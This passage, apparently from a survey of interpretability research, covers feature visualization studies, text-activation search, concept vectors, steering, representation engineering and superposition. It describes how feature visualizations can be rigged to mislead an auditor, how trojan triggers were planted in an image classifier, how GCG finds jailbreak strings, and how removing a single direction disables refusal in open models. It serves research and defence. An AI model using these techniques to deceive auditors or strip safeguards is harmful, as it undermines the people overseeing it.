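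A second experiment, with 23 people, confirmed the advantage of photographs, and experts did no better than lay participants. Even with a single reference image, participants answered correctly 73% of the time with photographs and 65% with feature visualizations. The task somewhat favors photographs, because participants can match one photograph to another by general appearance. Borowski and colleagues chose this task because people mostly need to know how a network handles natural images.

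Their next study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), tested the claim that optimized images isolate the causes of a neuron's activation. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a neuron and made two copies, each with a gray or colored square covering a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Someone who knew what caused the activation should be able to pick the copy that activated the neuron more.

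The study involved 323 crowd workers, each of whom saw only one type of reference image. They scored about 67% with feature visualizations and 60% with no reference images. Photographs, a mixture of photographs and feature visualizations, and photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch all gave 66% to 67%. Two of the authors also took the test and had similar results. Feature visualizations helped a little, but the experiment showed no sign of the causal advantage that was supposed to justify the extra work of making them.

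### Visualizations that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can change its feature visualizations almost at will. They exploited the fact that an optimized image, which starts as noise, never looks much like a photograph. They trained a small classifier, E, to output 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images, and it was right 99.49% of the time. Then they combined it with a neuron for feathers, F, and a neuron for donuts, D:

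A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

where k is a large number. On a photograph E is 1, so the donut term vanishes and the new neuron A responds to feathers. During visualization E is 0, the feather term vanishes, and the image that emerges is a donut. They could even make the neurons display the Mona Lisa. When they altered every visualization in InceptionV1's last layer this way, its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

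A company could in principle use this trick to hide something from an auditor, although Geirhos and colleagues thought such cases might be rare. They were more interested in whether ordinary networks also process synthetic images differently from natural ones. They compared the activations caused by photographs of a class, such as cats, with those caused by the feature visualization for that class. In the first two-thirds of InceptionV1's layers, the activations for a class's photographs were no closer to those for its visualization than to those for photographs of other classes. The similarity to the visualization rose only in the last third. They accepted that early layers might differ, but the mismatch extended to middle layers that supposedly detect parts of objects. They tested only the 2017 method on one network's output neurons, so other methods might do better.

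Geirhos and colleagues also made a mathematical argument. An optimized image shows where a function reaches its maximum, but very different functions can share a maximum. For inputs between 0 and 1, both x¹⁰ and the tenth root of x rise from 0 to 1, but at 0.5, x¹⁰ is about 0.001 and the tenth root is about 0.93. They proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing where a function reaches its maximum and minimum, and its values there, can't guarantee better predictions at other inputs than guessing the midpoint between those values. The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't contradict the 82% result in Borowski's experiment. They recommended using feature visualizations to generate hypotheses but not to confirm them.

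### Looking for planted flaws

The case for synthetic images is stronger when the dataset lacks the input of interest. Searching the test images won't reveal that a classifier fails whenever a certain object appears if none of them contains that object. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark around this problem in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They trained 12 flaws, or *trojans*, into ResNet-50, an image classifier. For example, a smiley emoji pasted anywhere in a picture made the network label it "bullfrog", and a real fork in the scene could make it choose "cicada". Other trojans depended on the style of the whole image, such as a jellybean texture.

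They then applied nine tools that synthesize or assemble images likely to trigger a chosen answer. Each tool produced 100 images per trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that best met the tool's objective. For each tool, 100 people tried to identify the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine tools. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and no single tool led people to the right answer more than half the time on average. None of the tools worked well on the style trojans.

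The 2017 version of feature visualization, which builds the image from waves, was among the worst tools. A version that draws the image with a small auxiliary network was among the best when applied to the output neuron for the wrong answer. Visualizing neurons inside the network worked less well, perhaps because several neurons together represent a trigger. The other leading tools came from research on adversarial attacks. Real flaws may be harder to find than planted triggers, which networks tend to learn unusually strongly. But the test used only 12 trojans and multiple-choice answers, so a poor score is weak evidence that a tool is useless.

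### From pixels to words

Gradient ascent changes an input in small steps. A pixel can shift gradually from green to red, but there are no intermediate steps between the words "green" and "red". Word embeddings can change gradually, so Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) tried optimizing those instead in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, a paper for the first BlackboxNLP workshop. The optimized vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word's embedding, where 1 would mean the same direction.

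They got further with *Gumbel-softmax*. This method feeds the model a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary, adds some randomness to the weights, and gradually lowers a "temperature" to push the mixture towards a single word. Without the randomness, two words with scores of 2 and 1 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27 at temperature 1, while at temperature 0.1 the higher-scoring word gets more than 0.999.

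Poerner and colleagues used this method on a small recurrent model trained on image captions. Their optimized five-word texts weren't fluent, but they activated the model's neurons more strongly than the best texts in the training captions did. The top caption text for one neuron suggested that it responded to horse racing, while the optimized text, "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", suggested that it also responded to motorcycles.

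The same approach mostly failed on BERT. In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) started with sentences that already activated a neuron strongly, and often ended with a lower activation. They found two likely reasons. The method sometimes discarded the best word too early as the temperature fell. In one run it dropped "hands", the word that activated the neuron most, and was left with three word fragments that barely activated it. Words with similar embeddings could also produce very different activations, so being close to the right word didn't help the search find it. They had more success recovering a sentence from a whole layer's activations, especially in BERT's early layers.

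Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, dropped the requirement that the result be a word. They optimized a continuous input for each of 924 neurons and compared it with every word in BERT's vocabulary. The optimized inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the best real words. The word nearest to an optimized input was almost never the one that activated the neuron most. They concluded that single neurons don't represent words. However, they used no regularizer for single neurons, and in images, optimizing without one produces noise that activates a neuron far more than any photograph does. The gap may therefore reflect BERT's response to impossible inputs more than how its neurons process language.

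Research on attacking chatbots eventually supplied a better search method. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which finds strings of tokens that make a model produce objectionable content. It uses the gradient only to suggest replacement tokens, then runs each candidate through the model as real text. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, adapted it to activate chosen neurons or directions. They looked for a text t that maximizes

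f(t) − λ × (average surprise per token)

where f(t) is the activation and a token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives it. This has the same form as the formula for images, with a penalty for unlikely text in place of one for unnatural pixels. Since no one value of λ suits every neuron, they kept eight texts at once, each with its own value. In each of 300 rounds they made 32 variants of every text by changing one token, and kept the best variant for each λ.

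One neuron in the language model Pythia-12B responded most strongly to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e." The method also found the misspelling "exmaple" and odd combinations such as "ie example, if", which would be hard to find in ordinary text. For texts of roughly normal fluency, activations were 1 to 1.5 higher than the highest in 500 million tokens of training data. But results for this neuron varied widely between runs, with the highest activation ranging from 2.4 to 10.2. On random directions, the method clearly beat a search through 100 million tokens only when gibberish was allowed. When the text had to be reasonably natural, searching the data worked slightly better.

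The text papers knowingly revived earlier work and mostly cited it. Poerner cited Simonyan and DeepDream, but not Erhan or *Feature Visualization* (2017). Bäuerle and Wexler took their method from Poerner and thanked her for her advice. Baeumel cited both of these text papers, along with Erhan and *Feature Visualization*. Thompson and colleagues cited the same two text papers and *Feature Visualization*, but not Baeumel's paper, which had come out only two months before. They thanked Martin Wattenberg for a conversation that inspired the project. Wattenberg had also advised Bäuerle and Wexler, and he appears in the acknowledgments of *Feature Visualization*.

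### Why safety researchers moved on

Feature visualization's developers recognized early that it hadn't shown how neurons connect to what the network does in practice, and said so in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Google Research's follow-up to the 2017 article. The Circuits thread addressed this by studying weights. Several Circuits researchers then turned to language models, where they could no longer generate images for the neurons they studied. Olah had helped develop feature visualization, so the community's founders can't have dropped it because they forgot it.

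Distill, the main outlet for this work, closed at about the same time. In July 2021, *Distill Hiatus* (Distill, 2021) announced a break of at least a year. The journal's volunteer editors were burnt out, having sometimes spent 50 hours or more improving a single early article. They also no longer thought interactive articles needed a journal, and encouraged authors to self-publish. Nothing in the announcement suggests that they had lost faith in feature visualization. Distill's website now gives its dates as 2016 to 2021 and calls the hiatus indefinite.

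Researchers also kept using the simpler method of showing the inputs that most activate a neuron. It works as easily on text as on images, and one pass through a dataset can find examples for thousands of neurons, whereas Thompson's search took about 200 seconds per run. OpenAI used it to label neurons, and Anthropic used it in its 2023 work on sparse autoencoders. Borowski's results suggest that researchers lose little by using it on image networks, at least when people want to predict responses to ordinary photographs. Its known weakness in language models, which Bolukbasi found in BERT, is that the top examples from one dataset can suggest a meaning that another dataset contradicts.

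Vision researchers have since adopted some of these practices. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that whole images were often uninformative for early-layer features, which may respond to a single small patch. It therefore showed the most activating patches, much as language researchers highlight individual tokens.

### New versions since 2025

Vision researchers have kept improving feature visualization. MACO fixes the strength of each wave pattern in an image and optimizes only how the waves line up, which keeps the result closer to natural images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) applies it to vision transformers, and to directions as well as neurons. But *VITAL* (2025) found that most existing methods, including MACO, produced repetitive patterns and struggled with newer networks such as vision transformers. Its own method produced clearer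 images but still had trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) also covers both older and newer image networks. It presents the move from output neurons to intermediate layers as a departure from most earlier work, but the 2017 article came with visualizations of every channel in InceptionV1, including those in the middle layers. Researchers can lose track of how far others have taken a method even when it has stayed in use.

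Researchers have also applied the technique to image generators. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) optimizes inputs to activate features inside diffusion models, which create images by removing noise in steps, and describes this as an extension of the classical method. *DifFRACT* (2026) also studies diffusion models, but uses the simpler approach of running 100,000 prompts and keeping the five that activate each feature most.

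For language models, *ContextBench* (2025) built on Thompson's algorithm, credited the vision work of 2015 and 2017, and used a language model to help make the optimized text more fluent. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) took up Thompson's suggestion and applied the approach to sparse autoencoder features, using Google's Gemma 2 2B. They first searched more broadly for promising starting texts, to avoid getting stuck on poor ones, and their method consistently beat earlier ones. They still called the area underexplored.

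Optimized text may have the same problem that Geirhos found in images. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) compared optimized prompts with natural ones that led to similar outputs. Simple classifiers could distinguish the two using the model's activations at every layer, so an optimized prompt may produce the right response through unusual internal processing.

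## Concept vectors, from word analogies to steering language models

To make a concept vector, a researcher picks a concept, collects examples with and without it, and finds a direction in the network's activations that separates the two groups. Labeling and feature visualization instead start with a neuron and look for the concept it responds to. Researchers first made concept vectors with word embeddings and then with image networks. AI safety researchers now use them to change what language models write, which they call *steering*.

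### Word arithmetic and the gender direction

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that differences between word embeddings can represent relationships. To answer "man is to woman as king is to what?", a program computes king + (woman − man) and picks the word whose vector is closest in direction to the result, which is "queen". Mikolov's software, word2vec, made the method famous, although Saphra and Wiegreffe trace such methods to research on word meaning from several years earlier.

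The usual tests overstated how well the method worked. By convention, the program may not answer with any of the three words in the question. In 2016 Tal Linzen, who later co-organized the first BlackboxNLP workshop, showed that without this rule the nearest word is often one of those three, such as "king". The difference between "man" and "woman" is small, so adding it to "king" doesn't move the vector far. Once "king" is excluded, its closest neighbor may well be the right answer. Linzen found that a program could solve many analogies, particularly those about plurals, by ignoring the first two words and returning the nearest neighbor of the third.

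Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used the same arithmetic to study stereotypes. In embeddings trained on Google News, the difference between "man" and "woman" was also close to the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker". They took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction that the differences within the pairs had in common. Then they removed this direction from words that ought to be neutral. For a word vector w and a gender direction g of length 1, the new vector is

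w − (w·g)g

rescaled to length 1. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", kept their gender component. Crowd workers had judged 19% of the she–he analogies from the original embedding to be stereotyped, and the figure fell to 6%. Bolukbasi and colleagues also noted that Ben Schmidt had independently found the bias and proposed a simpler removal method.

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also connect neutral words to one another. They estimated that it accounted for 67% of the association that put "receptionist" nearer to "softball" than to "football". Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2019 that removing the gender direction left much of this structure in place and mostly hid the bias from measures based on that direction. They took the words with the strongest gender bias in the original embedding and sorted them into two clusters using only the corrected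 vectors. The clusters matched the original male and female groups in more than nine cases out of ten. "Nurse" was no longer nearer to "she" than to "he", but it was still grouped with other stereotypically female words.

### Testing image classifiers for concepts

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) brought concept vectors to image classifiers. Its method, *testing with concept activation vectors* (TCAV), estimates whether a concept such as stripes matters to a class such as zebra. The network doesn't need a label for the concept, and 30 pictures from a search engine can be enough to define it.

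1. *Collect examples.* The researcher gathers pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and records the activations of one layer.
2. *Find the vector.* A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface, and the vector at right angles to that surface, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept vector v.
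3. *Measure sensitivity.* For each zebra photograph x, the researcher computes how fast the zebra score would rise if the layer's activations moved slightly along v.
4. *Count.* The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which the score would rise.

If f(x) is the layer's activations and h turns them into the zebra score, the sensitivity in the third step is

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

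For example, a layer with two neurons might have a concept vector of (0.8, 0.6). If the gradient of the zebra score for one photograph is (2, −1), the sensitivity is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1. This is positive, so the photograph counts towards the TCAV score. If 90 of 100 photographs have a positive sensitivity, the TCAV score is 0.9.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with a different random set each time. They accepted a concept only if a *t*-test showed that its average score differed from 0.5, the value expected if the direction had nothing to do with the class. Accepted concepts included red for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. In a controlled experiment where they knew roughly how much the network relied on a concept, TCAV scores closely matched that reliance, while people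 who looked at saliency maps couldn't identify it.

The score counts only signs, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every photograph scores 1. It also depends on the examples used to find the vector. If most of the striped things were animals on grass, the vector might partly represent grass. The researchers checked for this by sorting other pictures by their similarity to a vector and by visualizing the vector with activation maximization. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, the closest were pinstripes.

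Researchers working on image generation were meanwhile adding concept vectors to change pictures. In 2015 Alec Radford, Luke Metz and Soumith Chintala averaged the generator inputs for a few smiling women, subtracted the average for women with neutral expressions, and added the average for neutral men. Given the resulting vector, the generator produced pictures of smiling men. Two years later Paul Upchurch and colleagues applied a similar method to the activations of an image classifier. To add glasses to a face, for example, they subtracted the mean activations for faces without glasses from the mean for faces with glasses, added a multiple of the difference to the face's activations, and then searched for a picture that would produce the new activations.

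Kim and colleagues cited Mikolov's word vectors and similar work on image generators, and described TCAV as an extension of the idea.

### From word vectors to steering

Upchurch's procedure carries over to text almost unchanged. A researcher runs a language model on two sets of prompts, one with the concept and one without, and records the activations at one layer. The *difference-in-means* vector is

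v = (mean activations with the concept) − (mean activations without it)

While the model generates text, the researcher adds αv to the activations at that layer, where α sets the strength. The later layers then process the altered activations as usual.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. Two cheerful prompts give activations of (5, 3) and (3, 1), with a mean of (4, 2), and two gloomy ones give (2, 1) and (0, 1), with a mean of (1, 1). The vector for cheerfulness is the difference between the means, (3, 1). If a new prompt gives activations of (1, 2), steering with α = 0.5 adds half of this vector and changes them to (2.5, 2.5). If a later layer scores the word "wonderful" as the first activation minus half the second, its score rises from 0 to 1.25. A larger α raises the score further, but eventually the activations become so unlike those seen in training that the model's text is incoherent.

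TCAV uses the same addition with an infinitely small α and measures how fast a class score changes, while steering uses a large α and runs the rest of the model on the result.

NLP researchers were controlling the text of language models by changing the models' activations before safety researchers took up the idea. OpenAI's sentiment neuron of 2017 is a special case, a steering direction made up of a single neuron. In 2019 Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues changed the topic and sentiment of GPT-2's text by adjusting its activations at each step with the gradient of a small classifier. In 2022 Nishant Subramani and colleagues coined the phrase "latent steering vectors" for vectors that make GPT-2 produce a particular sentence, and found each one by gradient descent. They also averaged the vectors for positive reviews and those for negative reviews, then used the difference between the two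 averages to turn one kind of review into the other.

Alex Turner and colleagues, writing on the AI Alignment Forum in 2023, came to the idea through a maze-solving agent. They found that adding a vector to its activations could send it to the top right corner. They then steered GPT-2 XL with the difference between its activations on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". In a later paper, they acknowledged the vectors Subramani had learned and said their own method differed because it required no optimization.

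*An Introduction to Representation Engineering*, a LessWrong post, credits Turner's group with being the first to extract concept vectors from a large language model's activations and use them to steer its behavior. The claim holds if "extract" excludes finding vectors by gradient descent. However, the post describes the earlier steering vectors only as a way to produce an exact sentence and omits Subramani's sentiment experiment.

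A second line of work on steering language models came directly from TCAV. Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote it, worked with Kenneth Li's group on *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which shifted the activations of selected attention heads to make a model's answers more truthful.

### Representation engineering

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, gave the approach its most popular name and applied it to many safety problems. They contrasted their "top-down" study of whole patterns of activation with the "bottom-up" study of neurons and circuits. They divided their approach into *reading*, which measures a concept, and *control*, which changes it. Andy Zou and half of his 20 coauthors listed the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, as an affiliation.

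Their reading method, Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), uses a prompt such as "Consider the amount of happiness in the following", followed by a short scenario and the words "The amount of happiness is". They recorded the activations at the last token, where the model is about to answer. For processes such as honesty, they compared activations on the same text after opposite instructions. They grouped the activations into pairs, took the differences, and used the first principal component as the "reading vector". Between 5 and 128 examples usually sufficed. The dot product of this vector with new activations measures the concept.

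PCA finds directions along which data vary, so it would miss a difference that was identical in every pair. For processes such as honesty, Zou and colleagues flipped the sign of every other difference. If every pair differs by (3, 1), the data become (3, 1), (−3, −1), (3, 1) and so on, which vary only along the shared direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues had done the equivalent in 2016 by measuring each word from the midpoint of its pair.

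The simplest way to control the model was to add or subtract the reading vector. This pushes every input the same way, so a second method computed a new vector for each input by running it with two contrasting prompts. The second method worked much better but took more computation, so a third trained small additions to the model's weights to reproduce its effect.

These simple methods produced large gains on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Three Llama 2 chat models averaged 32% on its multiple-choice version under standard testing and 47% with a better scoring method. Choosing the answer that scored highest on the truthfulness vector raised the average to between 57% and 61%, depending on the examples used to find the vector.

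Another experiment used a vector to control a model's output. Llama 2 13B could complete 89% of a set of famous quotations word for word. The researchers found a vector that separated well-known opening lines of books from imitations written by GPT-4, and subtracted it while the model completed the quotations. Exact completions fell to 38%. Subtracting a vector with the same entries in random order left the figure at 87%, so the drop did not come from just disturbing the model. Subtracting the original vector barely changed the model's accuracy on the dates of historical events, which went from 97.2% to 96.2%.

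Safety researchers soon applied difference-in-means vectors to more specific behaviors. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction largely controlled whether chat models refused harmful requests. Removing it made 13 open models comply with such requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Anyone who can download a model's weights can therefore disable this safeguard with little computation.

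*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Arditi and others in a project with Anthropic, automated the choice of examples. Given a trait's name and description, a language model wrote opposing instructions and a set of questions. The researchers then subtracted the mean activations for answers without the trait from the mean for answers with it. They focused on evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Movement along these vectors during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset) correlated with changes in the corresponding behavior. The vectors also helped flag training data likely to cause such changes. Steering against a trait after fine-tuning reduced it but tended to damage general ability. Adding the unwanted vector during fine-tuning often worked better, because it reduced the pressure on the weights to shift in that direction.

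### Erasing a concept

NLP researchers had kept working on removal after Gonen and Goldberg's criticism. In 2020, Gonen, Goldberg, Shauli Ravfogel and others published *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict a property such as gender, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats this on what remains until a new classifier does no better than chance. Yanai Elazar and colleagues used INLP in *amnesic probing* (2021), which erases a property and checks whether the model's predictions get worse.

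INLP can remove many directions and damage other information. LEACE, published in 2023 by Nora Belrose, Ravfogel and others, replaced INLP's repeated training with a formula. It relies on a proof that, under the usual ways of scoring predictions, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activations. LEACE makes these averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers, which may still recover the property.

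In the two-neuron steering example, the means for cheerful and gloomy prompts were (4, 2) and (1, 1), and their difference was (3, 1). Removing the component along (3, 1) turns both means into (−0.2, 0.6), which eliminates the linear signal. If the estimated direction had been (1, 0) instead, the means would become (0, 2) and (0, 1), and a classifier could still tell the groups apart. Gonen and Goldberg's result is similar, because a direction that captures the difference between "he" and "she" need not capture every difference between stereotypically male and female words.

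### Belinkov's objection

When *Representation Engineering* appeared, Yonatan Belinkov wrote a post welcoming it as important work but complaining that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who collected the post, add that the omitted work included direct precedents and improved baselines.

The paper's references support the complaint for language research, but not for the field as a whole. Zou and colleagues cited Mikolov, the 2016 gender paper, TCAV, *Net2Vec*, Radford and Upchurch on image generation, Turner's posts, LEACE, and another 2023 paper on erasure led by Ravfogel. They did not cite INLP, amnesic probing, Dathathri or Subramani. They also left out Belinkov's own 2022 survey of probing and Mario Giulianelli's experiment from the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which had used classifiers to correct a language model's hidden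 states. In reviewing concept representations, they covered earlier work, mainly on vision, and recent work on large language models, but skipped most of the NLP research in between.

The gap affected what Zou and colleagues claimed. They wrote that a view centered on patterns across many neurons "currently has no analogue in machine learning". But in 2018, Dalvi and colleagues had justified their work ranking individual neurons by pointing out that language researchers mostly studied whole vectors. Zou and colleagues also proposed testing whether a representation is necessary by removing it and measuring the loss of performance, which they compared to lesion studies in neuroscience. Amnesic probing had applied the same test to language models two years earlier.

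The methods themselves were mostly old, as a comparison of procedures shows:

| Work | How it finds the direction | What it does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | PCA on pairs of words | removes it from word vectors |
| Kim and colleagues | linear classifier on two sets of images | measures its effect on a class score |
| Upchurch and colleagues | difference of means for two sets of images | adds it to edit an image |
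| Turner and colleagues | difference between two prompts | adds it while the model writes |
| Zou and colleagues | PCA on pairs of prompts | measures, adds or removes it |
| *Persona Vectors* | difference of means for two sets of answers | measures it, and adds or subtracts it in use or training |

*On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering*, a post on an AI safety forum, made a related criticism of the reading method. Training a linear classifier on activations was already extremely well known, and it seemed to work just as well for reading in the paper's own comparison, though one experiment is little evidence either way. Zou later agreed that ordinary probes are a form of representation reading, but argued that LAT often needs no labels and that probes often generalize poorly and fail when used for control.

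"Representation engineering" is therefore best described as a revival of an older idea under a new name. Its developers acknowledged the idea's history in word embeddings and vision. They didn't discuss the NLP papers missing from their references, though they may have read them. The new name has nevertheless shaped how later researchers see the subject. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) still introduces it as a "novel paradigm". By contrast, the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues covers amnesic probing and concept erasure alongside steering.

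Some of the 2023 results were new. Turner's method could steer open-ended text with a vector from a single pair of prompts and no training. Zou and colleagues worked with models of up to 70 billion parameters and studied concepts, such as lying and seeking power, that earlier NLP models could hardly have represented well enough to test. They also showed that one simple method works across many such concepts, which the papers on gender or sentiment could not have shown alone.

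### How reliable is steering?

A steering vector that works on average can still fail on many inputs. In 2024 Daniel Tan and colleagues found that the effect of steering varied widely between inputs, and that for some concepts a reasonable change in the prompt made it unreliable. Some of the variation came from irrelevant patterns, such as a bias toward one answer letter in multiple-choice questions.

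In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Joschka Braun and colleagues built steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt. On average, all seven kinds of vector moved the model in the intended direction, but they often had the opposite effect on individual inputs. Vectors from different kinds of prompt often pointed in different directions, but no kind was clearly best.

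Steering worked better when the differences between paired examples pointed the same way, which a researcher can check before steering. In the two-neuron example, pairing the prompts in order gives differences of (3, 2) and (3, 0), with a cosine similarity of 0.83. Differences of (3, 3) and (3, −1) would have a similarity of only 0.45. Their average, (3, 1), would give the same steering vector, but it would match the individual differences less closely. Similarly, in word analogies, a single "woman − man" vector is useful only if the difference is consistent from pair to pair.

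AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, found that prompting was better at steering models than any of the activation-based methods it tested, although difference-in-means vectors were among the best at detecting concepts. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) lists reduced performance and difficulty steering models among the main risks of representation engineering. These results are evidence against using activation steering as a general replacement for prompts, but they matter less where prompting doesn't work, such as when researchers want to monitor a trait that the model doesn't mention or counteract a change during training.

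## Superposition, disentanglement and mixed selectivity

A layer of 100 neurons can represent at most 100 features as directions at right angles to one another, but a network may need many more. If it represents more than 100, some directions must overlap, and single neurons will respond to several unrelated things. Researchers in neuroscience, machine learning and NLP had all described something similar before AI safety researchers began to study it as *superposition*. In 2023 Stephen Casper, who had led the research on planted trojans in image classifiers, argued on the AI Alignment Forum that the safety community's work on superposition was less novel than it seemed, because others had long studied the problem as "entanglement". Whether he was right depends on what these terms mean.

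### Codes in the brain

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe compared ways for neurons to represent 16 objects, one for each combination of four shapes and four colors. In a *local* code every object has its own neuron, such as one for red triangles. A *semi-local* code needs only eight neurons, four for the shapes and four for the colors. A *highly distributed* code needs four, because four neurons that are either on or off have 2⁴ = 16 patterns of activity.

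In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) argued that "distributed" covers two different strategies. The eight-neuron code uses composition, which builds each object from separate features. The four-neuron code uses superposition, which needs fewer neurons but can represent only one object at a time, because combining the patterns for two objects may produce the pattern for a third. Olah did not claim that the distinction was new and asked readers to send him earlier work. Neuroscientists had already noticed that the terms were confusing. In *Local versus distributed*, Spratling (2005) called "local" and "distributed" a poor taxonomy.

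Neuroscientists say a neuron has *mixed selectivity* when it encodes a combination of variables. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* credits Rigotti and colleagues with coining the term to describe neurons in the prefrontal cortex. A neuron that adds 5 spikes for anything red and 3 for any circle mixes color and shape linearly, while one that fires only for red circles mixes them nonlinearly. Researchers are mostly interested in nonlinear mixing. In *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2022) measured it in monkeys during a memory task.

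Nonlinear mixing makes information easier to use. Suppose one neuron signals A and another signals B. No weighted sum of the two is 1 when exactly one of them is active and 0 otherwise. Adding a third neuron that fires only when both are active makes this possible, because A + B − 2 × (A and B) gives this result. The brain then uses three dimensions for two variables, whereas superposition uses fewer dimensions than there are features. The terms can also conflict, since Thorpe's red-triangle neuron has a single meaning in Olah's vocabulary, but a neuroscientist who varied color and shape separately would report nonlinear mixed selectivity.

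Some neuroscientists also applied the term "mixed selectivity" to artificial networks. In 2016, *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* reported it in 99.9% of the 1,000 neurons in a simulated network. Others found that variables mixed in single neurons can still be separated across a population. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* describes this for color and motion in recordings from monkeys. Interpretability researchers use the same idea when they look for directions in activation space instead of single neurons.

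### Disentangled factors and word senses

In machine learning, Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent set out the goal of *disentangling* in *Representation Learning* (2012). They reasoned that data result from several factors that tend to change independently, and that a good representation would separate these factors while discarding as little information as possible. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) uses photographs of faces as an example. A person's identity and expression both affect the pixels, and a representation that separated them would help a program recognize either one.

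Researchers used different standards for disentanglement. In *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), Bengio wanted a simple, preferably linear, transformation to recover each factor, ideally from just a few elements of the representation. Many later researchers required a change in one factor to change only one element. A representation that fails this stricter test is *entangled*.

NLP researchers were using the word "superposition" by 2016. A word embedding gives "tie" a single vector, although the word can mean an item of clothing or a drawn match. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that this vector is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have, and that the weights are the senses' shares of the word's occurrences. If "tie" meant clothing 60% of the time and a draw 40% of the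 time, then

v(tie) ≈ 0.6 v(clothing) + 0.4 v(draw)

To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words into artificial words with two meanings. The vectors from a standard embedding method had an average cosine similarity to the predicted vectors of 0.91 with ten pairs and 0.77 with 30,000 pairs. A vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so to recover the senses they looked for about 2,000 directions that could be reused across the whole vocabulary.

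Chris Olah and his coauthors arrived at the idea of superposition by studying polysemantic neurons in image networks. They had shown such neurons in a 2017 article and named them in *Zoom In* (2020). One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron for cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and his coauthors reasoned that this saves neurons. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two don't appear together.

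### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, defined superposition as representing more features than a layer has dimensions, and showed when a network benefits from it. They trained small networks to compress a list of feature values, x, into a shorter vector, h, and then recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction for one feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b contains a learned constant for each feature. Training reduced the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance. A feature's *sparsity* was the probability that its value was zero. Otherwise, its value was a random number between 0 and 1.

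Take three features and two dimensions. The network can place three vectors of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of the three vectors is −0.5. Suppose b is zero and only the first feature is active, with a value of 1. Then h = (1, 0), and its dot products with the three vectors are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU changes these to 1, 0 and 0, which match the input. If the first two features are both 1, h = (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU changes the −1 to 0, but the network outputs 0.5 for two features that should each be 1. If all three features are 1, the vectors sum to zero and the network outputs 0 for each feature.

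Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, all are equally important, and each is active with probability p, independently of the others. Two active features cause a squared error of 0.5 and three cause an error of 3, so the expected error is

3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

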